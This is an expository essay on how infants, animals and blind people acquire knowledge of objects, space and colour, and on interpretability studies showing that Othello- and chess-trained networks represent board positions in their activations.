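Several arguments about text assume that a child learns what cups do by watching and handling them. Psychologists have tested this assumption on infants too young to handle objects much, on young animals and infants whose movement they could control, and on people who grew up without sight or without normal movement. They found that some parts of a child's world model depend heavily on one sense or on movement, while others hardly depend on either.

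### The screen and the box

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that infants under about nine months don't search for a toy that someone has covered with a cloth, although they can lift a cloth and can grasp a toy. He concluded that for a young infant an object stops existing when it goes out of sight. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, suspected that the infants couldn't yet do one thing in order to do another, such as lift the cloth to get the toy, so they designed a test in which an infant only had to look.

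A looking-time experiment infers what an infant expects from how long it looks at possible and impossible events. Researchers first repeat one event until the infant loses interest, which they call habituation, and then change something. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, began by showing infants a screen hinged at the floor like a drawbridge. It swung up and over until it lay flat on the far side, then swung back. Once an infant's looking time had fallen by half, a box appeared behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped where it would have touched it, and came back. In the impossible event, the screen swung all the way over, through the space where the box had been, and when it came back the box was standing there again. (An assistant had lowered the box through the floor and raised it again.)

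At four and a half months, infants looked longer at the full swing, even though they had just grown tired of it. An infant who forgot about the box once it was out of sight should have preferred the shorter swing, because it was new. A control group that saw the same two movements without a box had no preference.

| Infants | Seconds looking at full swing | Seconds looking at shorter swing |
|---|---|---|
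| 4½ months, box | 29.2 | 17.7 |
| 4½ months, no box | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 3½ months, box, quick to habituate | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| 3½ months, box, slow to habituate | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| 3½ months, toy, quick to habituate | 22.0 | 14.2 |
| 3½ months, toy, slow to habituate | 23.2 | 26.4 |

The younger infants showed no overall preference. Baillargeon found one only after dividing them by how quickly they had lost interest in the first phase. Dividing a group after seeing the data can produce false patterns, so she repeated the experiment on 24 more infants, with a Mr. Potato Head toy instead of the box, and found the same split. This makes the result more believable, but it comes from only 21 quick infants across the two experiments and applies only to some infants of that age.

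### What looking time measures

An infant may look longer at something for reasons unrelated to physics. Infants tend to prefer a familiar event until they have taken it in, and then prefer a new one. The full swing was familiar, so some infants may have kept watching it because they were still taking it in.

*Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?* (Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling, 2000) tested this by varying what infants saw first. The researchers habituated 36 infants to one of three events, in which a screen made a full swing with no box present, stopped at a box, or seemed to swing through the box. They then showed every infant all three events, along with a short swing with no box. If infants find it odd for a screen to pass through a box, they should look longest at that event whatever they saw first. Bogartz and colleagues concluded that looking times depended on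 what was new or familiar to each infant.

*Pupillometric VoE paradigm* (VoE stands for violation of expectation) describes a similar difficulty in an experiment by Dunn and Bremner, in which six-month-olds looked longer when an object did something it shouldn't, but also when it was merely new. The same paper used pupil widening as a measure of surprise and found that 18-month-olds kept track of a hidden object but 10-month-olds did not. The two measures therefore suggest different ages for what looks like the same knowledge. Pupil widening may be a less sensitive measure than looking time, so the 10-month-olds' result doesn't prove that they lacked this knowledge.

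An infant's brain can apparently register where an object is without using that information to guide a reach. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* recounts that eight-month-olds look longer when someone retrieves an object from the wrong one of two hiding places. Yet nine-month-olds who have found a toy at place A often keep searching there after watching someone hide it at place B. Similarly, researchers may find a fact in a network's activations that the network does not use.

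An infant's looking time resembles the penalty in next-token prediction, because both are measured after an outcome and reflect how unexpected it was. Both can be high merely because something is unfamiliar. Where the infant looks before the outcome is a more direct sign of a prediction, and it can disagree with looking time, according to *Actions Seen through Babies’ Eyes*.

The no-box control is still hard to explain away, and in hundreds of studies infants have responded to events that broke physical expectations. By five months, they probably keep some record of a hidden object and the space it fills. Looking times don't establish that the record is detailed or that infants can reason with it.

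### Innate, or learned early

Elizabeth Spelke holds that infants are born expecting the world to contain bounded objects that last and move along continuous paths. Baillargeon also considered the possibility that infants are instead born with a way of learning that lets them reach the same idea from only a few observations. At about three months, infants bring an object held in one hand to the middle of the body, look at it and feel it with the other hand, which lets them see their hands hide things and things hide their hands. Baillargeon's results didn't favour either account. They only ruled out explanations that require skills infants lack at three months, including Piaget's, which relied on coordinated action.

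The age at which an ability appears can't alone show whether it is innate or learned. *Primary Cognitive Categories Are Determined by Their Invariances* says that keeping a hidden object in mind is not innate, because infants acquire it at around five months. But an ability could emerge at that age without being learned, as milk teeth do. An ability seen at three months could also have been learned, because infants have had a fair amount of visual experience by then.

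Animals allow a cleaner test, because researchers can control what they see from birth. Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011) raised newly hatched chicks so that they never saw one object hide another. When an object they had become attached to disappeared, and only one of two screens could have concealed it, the chicks went to that screen. This is strong evidence that a brain can have innate expectations about hidden objects, though chicks, unlike human infants, have to cope with the world within hours of hatching.

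Infants develop these expectations at different times. In 1992 Spelke and colleagues tested four rules: objects move along continuous paths, don't pass through each other, fall if nothing supports them, and don't suddenly change their motion. Infants of up to four months looked longer at events that broke the first two rules, but not the other two. A four-month-old's model of the world therefore seems to include solid objects but little about gravity. If evolution supplied the expectation that objects are solid, the child starts with an inductive bias that a language model lacks and has to make up for with data.

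### Kittens, crawlers and mittens

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs into a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked and pulled the other round in a small cart, so both saw much the same scene. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a glass-topped table with a patterned surface just under the glass on one side and far below it on the other. *Rediscovering Richard Held* reports that the kittens that had walked distinguished the apparent drop from the shallow side, while the passengers showed no sign of doing so. According to *What Does Dorsal Cortex Contribute to Perception?*, the passengers also had trouble placing their paws by sight.

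Held and Hein concluded that an animal must move itself for its vision to develop normally. But *Where Is the Action in Perception?* suggests that the passengers may have seen depth perfectly well and not yet learned how to move their legs in response. Researchers later repeated the experiment with new groups of passengers. Some kittens controlled the movement of their own motorised cart, and others sat in a stationary cart in front of something interesting to watch. These attentive passengers did better on the visual cliff than ordinary ones. The psychologist Richard Walk, who helped to invent the visual cliff, thought movement matters mainly because it directs attention. If he was right, a learner could do without legs as long as something else directed its attention to the right parts of the scene.

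*The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) reviews several decades of research on how moving around affects infants, including experiments that lend them a vehicle. Much of the research is the reviewers' own. Mothers report that infants who have just learned to crawl will go straight off the edge of a bed, and that they start avoiding edges two to four weeks later. Infants can see a drop well before they start avoiding it. When someone lowers a six-month-old who can't yet crawl towards the shallow side of a visual cliff, the infant stretches out its arms to land. It doesn't do this over the deep side, but it settles happily on the glass there. Falls don't explain why infants start avoiding edges, because those who have fallen more aren't noticeably more careful.

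Campos and colleagues think the cause is a change in how infants keep their balance. When an infant crawls forward, the walls and furniture stream past at the edges of its view. Because this streaming always goes with its own movement, the infant comes to rely on it to stay steady. At the edge of a drop, the nearest surfaces are far away, so the streaming nearly stops and the infant feels unsteady.

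To test this, Dahl and colleagues took infants who could not yet crawl and gave half of them, chosen at random, practice driving a motorised cart with a joystick. They then measured how far all the infants swayed in a small room with moving side walls, and how their heart rates changed when they were lowered over the cliff. The drivers swayed more with the walls, and their hearts sped up more over the deep side than over the shallow side. Only the drivers who had become more sensitive to the walls showed the extra reaction to the drop, as the theory predicts. In another experiment, still unfinished when Anderson and colleagues wrote, experienced crawlers were more willing to cross the deep side through a corridor with patterned walls, which restore the streaming, than through one with plain white walls.

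Because the infants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that moving oneself causes the change. It also shows that the infants learned a connection between their own movement and what they saw. This is separate from knowing that falls can kill you, which people often write down. A reader could learn that fact thoroughly and have nothing that corresponds to the feeling of unsteadiness. Crawling isn't the only way to acquire that feeling, since some infants with no practice were sensitive to the moving walls and wary of the drop.

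Crawling is also associated with better searching. In one study that Anderson and colleagues review, all the infants were eight and a half months old. After a three-second delay, 76% of those who had been crawling or using a wheeled walker for at least nine weeks found a toy at place B, compared with 13% of those who couldn't move around. Infants who crawled on their bellies did no better than those who couldn't move around, perhaps because the effort left them no attention for anything else. In another study, experimenters hid a toy under one of two cups and carried the infant to the other side of the table. Infants who crawled on hands and knees found the toy 72% of the time, belly crawlers 30%, and those who couldn't crawl 25%. When the experimenters turned the table instead, the three groups did equally well.

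These studies compare infants who happened to start crawling at different ages, and early crawlers may have faster-developing brains. Anderson and colleagues say that nobody had yet shown that moving around causes better searching. But infants in Beijing who started crawling two to four months later than is usual in North America improved when they began, whatever their age, which suggests that age alone doesn't explain the improvement.

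The "sticky mittens" experiments tried to give infants practice at grasping before they could grasp. Amy Needham and colleagues put Velcro-covered mittens on three-month-olds, who could then pick up Velcro-covered toys by swatting at them. After about ten minutes a day for two weeks, the infants seemed to reach for and explore objects more than others their age. Van den Berg and Gredebäck reviewed the 17 studies that followed in *The sticky mittens paradigm* (2020). They found strong evidence that the practice helps infants make sense of other people's actions, but the results on reaching and on attention were too mixed to support a conclusion. *Assessing the Impact of Movement Consequences on the Development of Early Reaching* describes one of the experiments, in which infants wore either sticky mittens or ordinary ones. Only those in ordinary mittens ended up reaching more than infants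 with no training.

van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022), in *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study*, then ran a larger test in Sweden and published their plan in advance. They assigned 96 infants at random to sticky mittens, to watching a parent move the toys, or to no training. Over the two weeks, the share of time that infants spent reaching and grasping rose from 4.0% to 9.7%, and it rose about as much without training as with it. Parents gave the mittens an average of 90 minutes in total rather than the planned 140 or so, but leaving out the infants with the least practice didn't change the result. Klaus Libertus had co-written one of the original positive studies, so this wasn't a hostile replication. The mittens are now weak evidence that a little early action speeds up later action. Their effect on how infants understand other people has held up better, though it says little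 about whether infants need to act to learn physics.

### Children who cannot move freely

Some children are born with conditions that delay or prevent movement. Campos and colleagues followed seven infants with spina bifida, in which the spinal cord doesn't form properly, and tested them every month on finding a hidden toy. The infants succeeded on 14% of trials before they could crawl and on 64% afterwards, even though they started crawling at different ages, from eight and a half to thirteen and a half months. Another group of seven started crawling at an average age of nearly 20 months, and afterwards they too got better at following an adult's pointing and at recognising a shape when its size and colour changed.

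Differences in how well people find their way can last into adulthood. In a study by Simms, nine young adults with spina bifida and nine without it learned routes while someone drove them around. Those with spina bifida took longer, noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps. Among them, those who could walk did better than those who used wheelchairs. All these studies are hard to interpret because the conditions that impair movement often affect the brain as well. Anderson and colleagues cite work that separates the two and finds that the severity of each contributes independently.

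Spinal muscular atrophy gives a cleaner comparison, because it weakens the muscles but largely spares the parts of the brain used for thinking. Rivière and Lécuyer (2002) gave spatial search tasks to young children with a form of the disease that had prevented them from ever walking. These children performed about as well as healthy children, which suggests that children can learn where things are without ever walking.

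An experiment by Foreman and colleagues suggests why they didn't. Children aged four to six learned the positions of objects in a large room in one of four ways. Some walked on their own, and some walked where an experimenter led them. Others rode in a wheelchair, either along a route the experimenter chose or by telling the experimenter where to go. The children who chose the route remembered the positions best, whether they walked or rode. A child who can't move can still point, ask, and choose what to look at next. These choices, which a network in pretraining doesn't have, may give the child much of what other infants get from crawling.

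### Infants who investigate

Infants also choose what to handle, partly according to what has surprised them. Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants’ learning and exploration*, showed 11-month-olds a toy rolling down a ramp and behind a screen, towards a solid wall. When the screen was removed, some infants saw the toy resting against the wall, and others saw it on the far side, as if it had passed through. The experimenter then moved the toy up and down while a hidden speaker played a squeak. Next, the infants saw that toy and a new one moving together and heard the squeak again. Those who had seen the impossible event looked more towards the toy that had squeaked, so they had learned to connect it with the sound. The infants who had seen the toy stop at the wall showed no sign of having learned this.

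All the infants had the same ten seconds to look at the outcome, so longer viewing doesn't explain the difference. General excitement doesn't explain it either, because when the experimenter made a different toy squeak after an impossible event, infants learned nothing about that toy.

In another experiment the infants had 60 seconds to play. Those who had seen a toy pass through a wall preferred it to a new toy and tended to bang it. Those who had seen a toy pushed off a ledge without falling tended to drop it. Banging is a reasonable way to test whether something is solid, and dropping is a reasonable way to test whether it falls. But each group had only ten infants, and the result for dropping alone just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056, against 0.05), although the overall pattern was much clearer (p = 0.004).

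Perez and Feigenson (2022) asked whether infants in such experiments want an explanation or are simply drawn to strange objects. When infants could see a reason for the event, such as a hole in the wall, they no longer favoured the toy that had gone through it, which fits the idea that they were trying to find something out. Perez and Feigenson also describe an experiment in which 13-month-olds watched someone draw balls, apparently at random, from two boxes of mixed colours. The balls drawn from one box were all the same colour, and the infants later spent more time reaching into that box than into the other.

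### The blicket detector

By age three or four, children can also work out hidden causes from a few events. Alison Gopnik and colleagues test this with a "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks touch it. The experimenter tells the child that blickets make the machine go, and the child has to figure out which blocks are blickets. Since the word is made up and the blocks' appearance gives no clue, the child can't rely on what she already knows about the objects.

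In an experiment that Gopnik and colleagues published in 2001, children saw one of two demonstrations.

| | Block A alone | Block B alone | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause | Machine starts | Nothing happens | Machine starts, twice |
| Two causes | Machine starts, three times | Nothing happens once, then machine starts twice | Not shown |

In both demonstrations, the machine starts two of the three times B is on it. A learner who only counted how often B and the music went together would treat B the same way in both. But the children took account of what else was on the machine, and mostly said that B was a blicket in the second demonstration and not in the first, where A was enough to explain the music.

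Another version requires the child to revise a judgement about a block without seeing it again. A and B start the machine together, and then A starts it alone. Suppose that a share r of all blocks are blickets and that one blicket is enough. After the joint trial, at least one of the two must be a blicket, so the probability that B is one is

r / (1 − (1 − r)²) = 1 / (2 − r)

If a third of blocks are blickets, the probability that B is a blicket is 60% after A and B activate the detector together. If A then activates it alone, that explains the joint result, and the probability for B falls back to 33%. If A fails alone, B must be a blicket. Sobel, Tenenbaum and Gopnik (2004) found that four-year-olds adjust their answers in the right direction and are more likely to call B a blicket if they have seen that blickets are common. Three-year-olds were less consistent.

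Preschool children can learn which things cause which from a handful of trials, even when an adult carries out all of them. They also seek out trials. Schulz and Bonawitz (2007) showed children a box with two levers and two toys that popped up. If an adult had always pressed both levers together, so that nobody could tell which lever raised which toy, the children went back to that box even when they had a new one to play with. If the adult had pressed the levers separately, they preferred the new box. They apparently noticed that, given what they had seen, the box could work in more than one way, and observation alone can't always settle which is right.

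The blicket puzzle is also easy to put into words, which is why researchers now give it to language models.

### What people blind from birth know

Nobody can feel, hear or smell that a banana is yellow, so a person blind from birth who knows this must have learned it from other people, directly or by inference. According to the most radical version of the embodied theories described in *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* (2024), understanding a concept depends entirely on re-enacting the sensory and motor activity that goes with it. If so, blind people should have no real understanding of "yellow" or "glance".

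In the middle of the twentieth century, Thomas Cutsforth argued that blind children use visual words without any experience behind them, a habit he called verbalism, and that it seriously damages their thinking. Critics of language models now make a similar complaint. Cutsforth had asked children to list the attributes of things, and those blind from birth gave visual ones in 48% of their answers. *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects* describes later studies that weakened his claim, including one that found no difference between blind and sighted children in a word-association test.

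Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman made the best-known case against verbalism in *Language and Experience* (1985), a study of young blind children, including a girl called Kelli. When an adult told them to look up, sighted children in blindfolds tilted their heads back, while Kelli kept her head still and reached upwards with her hands. When told to touch something but not look at it, she tapped it, and when told she could look at it, she ran her hands all over it. For Kelli, as for sighted children, "look" meant exploring with the main sense she used to learn about objects. She also knew that sighted people look with their eyes and can do it from a distance. Landau and Gleitman argued that she couldn't have learned all this just from what was going on around her when people said "look", and that the grammar of the sentences must have helped. Sentence structure is available in text as well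 as in speech.

Marina Bedny's group has compared blind and sighted adults in more detail. In a 2019 study, both groups judged how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. Blind people distinguished peeking from staring, and light that flashes from light that glows, much as sighted people did. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) then asked 20 people blind from birth, and two groups of sighted people, to order and sort animals by their appearance. Blind and sighted people agreed substantially but not perfectly on size, height, shape and texture. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* (2025) notes, for example, that both said elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted said that bears are larger than cows.

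Blind and sighted people disagreed most about colour. This would be surprising if blind people learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, because colour was the property sighted people found easiest to put into words. Blind people's errors suggested that they mostly inferred an animal's appearance from its kind and habitat. For instance, they judged that bats have the skin texture of mammals and the shape of birds. Such reasoning works well for shape and texture but badly for colour, because close relatives such as polar bears and black bears can be different colours.

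A later study by Kim, Bedny and colleagues (2021) distinguished knowing the colours of particular objects from understanding how colour works. Blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to share a colour, and didn't expect this of two cars. They gave similar reasons and applied them in similar ways to invented objects. So the blind participants understood why colour tends to be fixed for fruit and warning signs but arbitrary for cars, even when they were unsure which colour an object had. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if language could teach only a list of facts.

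People may also know a colour fact without using it. In a study by Connolly and colleagues, which *Haptic Compensation* also describes, most blind participants named the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but ignored colour when they sorted the same items into groups. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) reports that differences between blind and sighted people in silent gestures and lists of features were again largest for animals, and that blind people listed fewer perceptual features for them. Most people see animals more often than they touch them. For objects that people handle, blind and sighted participants gestured about equally often.

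Wang, Bi and colleagues (2020) looked for these two kinds of knowledge in the brain by scanning blind and sighted people while they thought about the colours of objects. In sighted people, areas involved in seeing colour carried information about which objects had similar colours. Part of the left anterior temporal lobe, a region near the front of the side of the brain that is important for word meaning, carried this information in both groups. Sighted people thus seem to store colour knowledge in two forms, one derived from seeing and one that doesn't depend on it.

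### From a missing sense to no senses

These results count against the view that words for things one hasn't perceived must be meaningless. Language gave blind people a structured, usable understanding of a property that none of their senses could detect. It also gave them enough information to distinguish "glance" from "stare", though they had never done either. A text-only model has the same sort of evidence, and far more of it.

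But a person blind from birth, unlike a text-only model, can learn the shape of a cup by holding it, the size of a room by walking across it, and the distance of a car by listening. *Haptic Compensation* was motivated by the idea that touch may supply some of what sight would have. The close agreement between blind and sighted people on shape and texture therefore can't all be credited to language. Colour is the one property in these experiments that blind people could have learned about only through language, and they and sighted people agreed least about it.

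Even her understanding of colour draws on other experience. When she reasons that a stop sign has a fixed colour because drivers have to recognise it, she already knows about cars, roads, collisions and what people are trying to do. Harnad's learner needed to have seen horses and stripes before a description could teach "zebra", and blind people similarly start from what they have perceived by touch and hearing. They show how much language can add to a world model that is based on perception. A text-only model would have to learn that initial knowledge from language too.

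A blind child also hears most of her words while something relevant is happening, and she can ask what they mean. A network can't ask, but it is trained on so much more text that it could well learn more facts about colour than a blind adult knows, because enough people have written things like "bananas are yellow".

No experiment on people can reproduce learning from text alone. Even someone who is deaf and blind learns language by touch, from another person's hands.

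## Board positions recovered from lists of moves

A small network can learn from symbols alone, which no person can do, and researchers can choose a world for it that is simple enough to check everything it has learned. Board games work well because anyone can write down the rules and work out the true position after each move, which nobody can do for all the events behind a large body of text. The network receives only the names of the moves, in order, and is trained to predict the next one. The usual game is Othello, which Mollo and Millière relied on when they argued that pretraining might sometimes be enough for grounding.

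### One opening by hand

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. In the version researchers gave the network, the game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on E4 and D5, and Black moves first.

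Suppose Black plays F4. The white disc on E4 now lies between black discs on D4 and F4, so it turns black. White has only the disc on D5 left and must trap a black disc between it and a new one. D3 would trap D4, F3 would trap E4 along a diagonal, and F5 would trap E5.

| | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | | White may play | | White may play |
| 4 | | black | black | black |
| 5 | | white | black | White may play |
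| 6 | | | | |

White plays F5, which turns the disc on E5 white. Black replies with E6, which traps that disc between E6 and E4 and turns it black again. The network receives only "F4, F5, E6". The disc on E5 has changed colour twice without appearing in the list, and E6 was legal only because of the black disc on E4, which isn't in the list either.

In the main experiments, players choose at random among their legal moves. After F4, the best possible prediction gives each of the three legal replies, D3, F3 and F5, a probability of one third, for a penalty of log₂ 3 (about 1.58 bits). Strategy can't lower this penalty further, so training pushes the network towards identifying exactly which moves are legal.

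Keeping track of discs that don't yet affect which moves are legal also helps the network predict later moves. Whether Black opens with F4 or E3, E4 turns black and White has the same three legal replies. But if White then plays F3, Black can answer at F2 only after the F4 opening and at G3 only after the E3 opening. A network that kept only the list of White's legal replies would therefore make errors in predicting Black's next move.

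### Legal moves without the rules

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network, now known as Othello-GPT, on 20 million of these random games. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre, which are occupied from the start. Each token began as a random list of numbers, so the network started with no information that C4 is next to C5, or that there was a board.

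The network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time on games it had not trained on, compared with 93.29% before training. A second network, trained on about 140,000 human championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

Checking only the network's top prediction is a lenient test, because the network also gives some probability to other moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that the random-game network gave to illegal moves. The total stayed low for most of the game but rose to 7.1% by move 58. So the network has learned the rules well but not perfectly, and does worst when the board is nearly full.

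Memorised games can't explain this performance. Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was only 0.02%. The test is weaker than it sounds, because a game that opens with C5 can reach the same position as one in which Black plays C5 later. It rules out a network that stores sequences and looks them up, but a network could still pass by learning many partial patterns.

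### Reading the board from the activations

To test whether the network tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained 64 probes, one per square, to predict from the network's activations whether the square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, had an error rate of 20.4% at best. Probes with one extra layer of computation reduced the error to 1.7%. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network with random connections.

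In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell was not impressed at first that a probe could recover the board from a model's activations. If the activations held only a compressed copy of the move list, a powerful enough probe could learn to decompress the list and work out the board from it, so the probe's success would not show that the model represented the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same warning about these probes.

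The comparison with a random network partly answers this objection, because that network also preserves some information about the moves, and the probes couldn't recover the board from it. But training might have put the move list into a form that made the board easier for a probe to work out. And even if the trained network does represent the board, it might not use that representation.

### Changing a disc inside the network

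Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses the board position encoded in its activations by editing those activations. They took a game in progress, chose one disc to change, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output matched the new board. They repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers also use activations from earlier moves and could otherwise restore the old disc. They then let the network finish its prediction.

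Changing E5 from black to white in the position after F4 should make F5 illegal, because it no longer traps anything. D3 and F3 should stay legal, and C3, E3 and G3 should become legal, since White can now trap discs against E5 too. A network that worked directly from the move list would still predict F5.

Li and colleagues compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position across 1,000 positions that can arise in play. Without the edit, its predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors against the same boards.

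They then tried 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, like the one in the example, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is more convincing because no list of moves leads to such a board, so the edit can't have worked by making the activations resemble those for some other game. The later layers must compute legal moves from something very like a board.

Kenneth Li's article in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, illustrates the idea with an imaginary crow. The crow sits outside a window, hears two people call out their Othello moves, and begins calling out legal moves too. Later someone finds birdseed on the windowsill, arranged like the current position. When a prankster moves some of the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. In a world as small as Othello, the moves were enough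 to reveal the position, whereas Bender and Koller had assumed that their octopus, which also learned only from messages, couldn't discover what the messages referred to.

### Mine and yours

The linear probes failed because of how the discs were labelled. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda describes looking through the network's neurons and noticing some that fired on every other move. One seemed to respond to white on D1 and black on E2 at odd-numbered moves, and to the reverse at even-numbered ones. He realised that the network recorded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white.

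A little algebra shows why this defeated a linear probe. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. Then the colour, with +1 for black, is

c = m × t

A linear probe can add m and t in any proportion but can't multiply them. If it gives m a positive weight, it will be right on Black's turns and wrong on White's. It can still distinguish empty squares from occupied ones, which is why it did somewhat better than chance. A probe with an extra layer can do the multiplication, and Nanda suspects that Li's probes did this.

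The network's scheme also makes sense for its task. Swapping the colours of all the discs turns Black's legal moves into White's, so a network that codes each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent can use the same computation on every turn.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty". The probes got up to 99.6% of squares right, compared with 61.8% for guessing each square's most common content at that point in the game. Editing was also simpler, because they could give a disc to the other player by just adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours", a fixed list of numbers, to the activations.

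| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, reachable board (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, unreachable board (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's owner by addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Nanda's probe only computes a weighted sum, which can't play through a game, so his finding largely rules out the possibility that the probe was working out the board position itself. The finding made Mitchell rethink her position, and she was even more impressed after she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove it. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found that linear probes work even on an Othello network with a single layer.

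More recent work suggests that the representation is better organised than a list of 64 unrelated entries. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe from one vector for each square and one for each possible content. To read a square, the probe combines the activations with the vector for that square and the vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty". It reached 99% accuracy with little more than half as many adjustable numbers as the separate linear probes, and edits based on it worked almost perfectly. The square vectors also lay on a curved sheet that showed the board's rows and columns. So the network seems to have something like a general representation of "mine" that can be combined with any square, and it has recovered much of the board's layout from 60 arbitrary names.

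### Other networks and chess

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models of different designs and sizes, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Llama 2. When trained on the full set of random games, every model made illegal top predictions less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates were between 2.8% and 6.2%. Pretraining on ordinary text often didn't help. After training on all the championship games, GPT-2 was wrong 13.6% of the time with this pretraining and 5.6% without it.

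Yuan and Søgaard avoided probes, because a probe can pick up accidental correlations, and instead looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's on the same games. After the mapping, similarity ranged from 69% to 97% across pairs of models. They consider this the most solid evidence so far that the models learn the board, and a counterexample to the claims of Harnad and of Bender and Koller.

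The result shows only that different designs arrive at similar activations, not what those activations represent, because the method compares models with each other and never with the board. Two models might agree because both track which squares have been played and how far the game has gone. The models in these comparisons had also trained on only 20,000 games each and still made illegal predictions in 27% to 38% of cases on random games, so what they shared wasn't yet an accurate model of Othello. The very low error rates after full training replicate the original result on legal moves well, but the evidence that the network represents the board internally still comes mainly from probes and edits.

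Another possibility is that networks represent the board only when they are trained on random games. Random play covers the possibilities evenly because no strategy biases the moves. Human games are less even, and probes had worked less well on the network trained on championship games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship collection was too small. He trained networks on 16 million human chess games from a public website, 120 times as many as the championship collection had, giving them the written record one character at a time.

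The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes correctly identified which of 13 possible contents each square had for 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for an untrained network. As in Othello, the probes needed to distinguish "mine" from "yours". Karvonen then picked a piece the network was about to move and deleted it from the activations without changing the list of moves. After the edit, 92% of the network's moves were legal on a board without that piece. Without the edit, only about 41% were, mostly because the network still moved that piece. The edit was cruder than those in Othello and blurred the positions of other pawns.

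A linear probe of the chess network's activations could also tell strong players from weak ones with about 90% accuracy, against 69% for an untrained network. Karvonen used the difference between the network's activations in strong and weak players' games to make it play better or worse. The effect was largest in games that began with 20 random moves, where he raised its win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. His explanation is that after a random opening, the network predicts the moves of weak players.

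This bears on Sutton's complaint that language models predict what people would say rather than what will happen. Predicting a chess record well requires modeling both the board and the players, and this network partly modeled both.

### A bag of small rules

Othello-GPT has to reconstruct the board from the whole list of moves in a few parallel steps. Nanda and colleagues explain that it can't update the board after every move, as a person following a game does, because its eight layers allow only eight steps of computation in sequence and a game can last 60 moves.

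In 2024 a group of students in a training programme run by Nanda studied how the network works out the board. Mitchell describes one neuron they found, which applies roughly this rule: if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is often right, because a move to A4 has to trap something and this line is a likely place, but it can be wrong, because the move may have trapped discs in another direction instead. The students concluded that the network probably adds up the outputs of many such local rules rather than using a compact procedure for turning discs over. The rules' errors cancel out often enough to give the right board.

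Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to measure how much of the network works this way. They fitted a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no checks on the board, to each neuron. In the sixth of the eight layers, these trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. They then switched off the neurons whose trees matched a particular pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a move to H3 legal. For squares outside the centre, the move lost more than 90% of its probability in 34% of cases where that pattern made it legal, and in 8% of cases where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore roughly follow their rules. But the move usually kept at least 10% of its probability without them, so the network has other ways of finding it that the short rules don't capture.

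The network also has shortcuts for finding legal moves without working out the whole board. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which it had the whole board right with the layer at which it had the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes had the moves right at an earlier layer. This became more common towards the end, when most empty squares are legal anyway. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in late positions, so it seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

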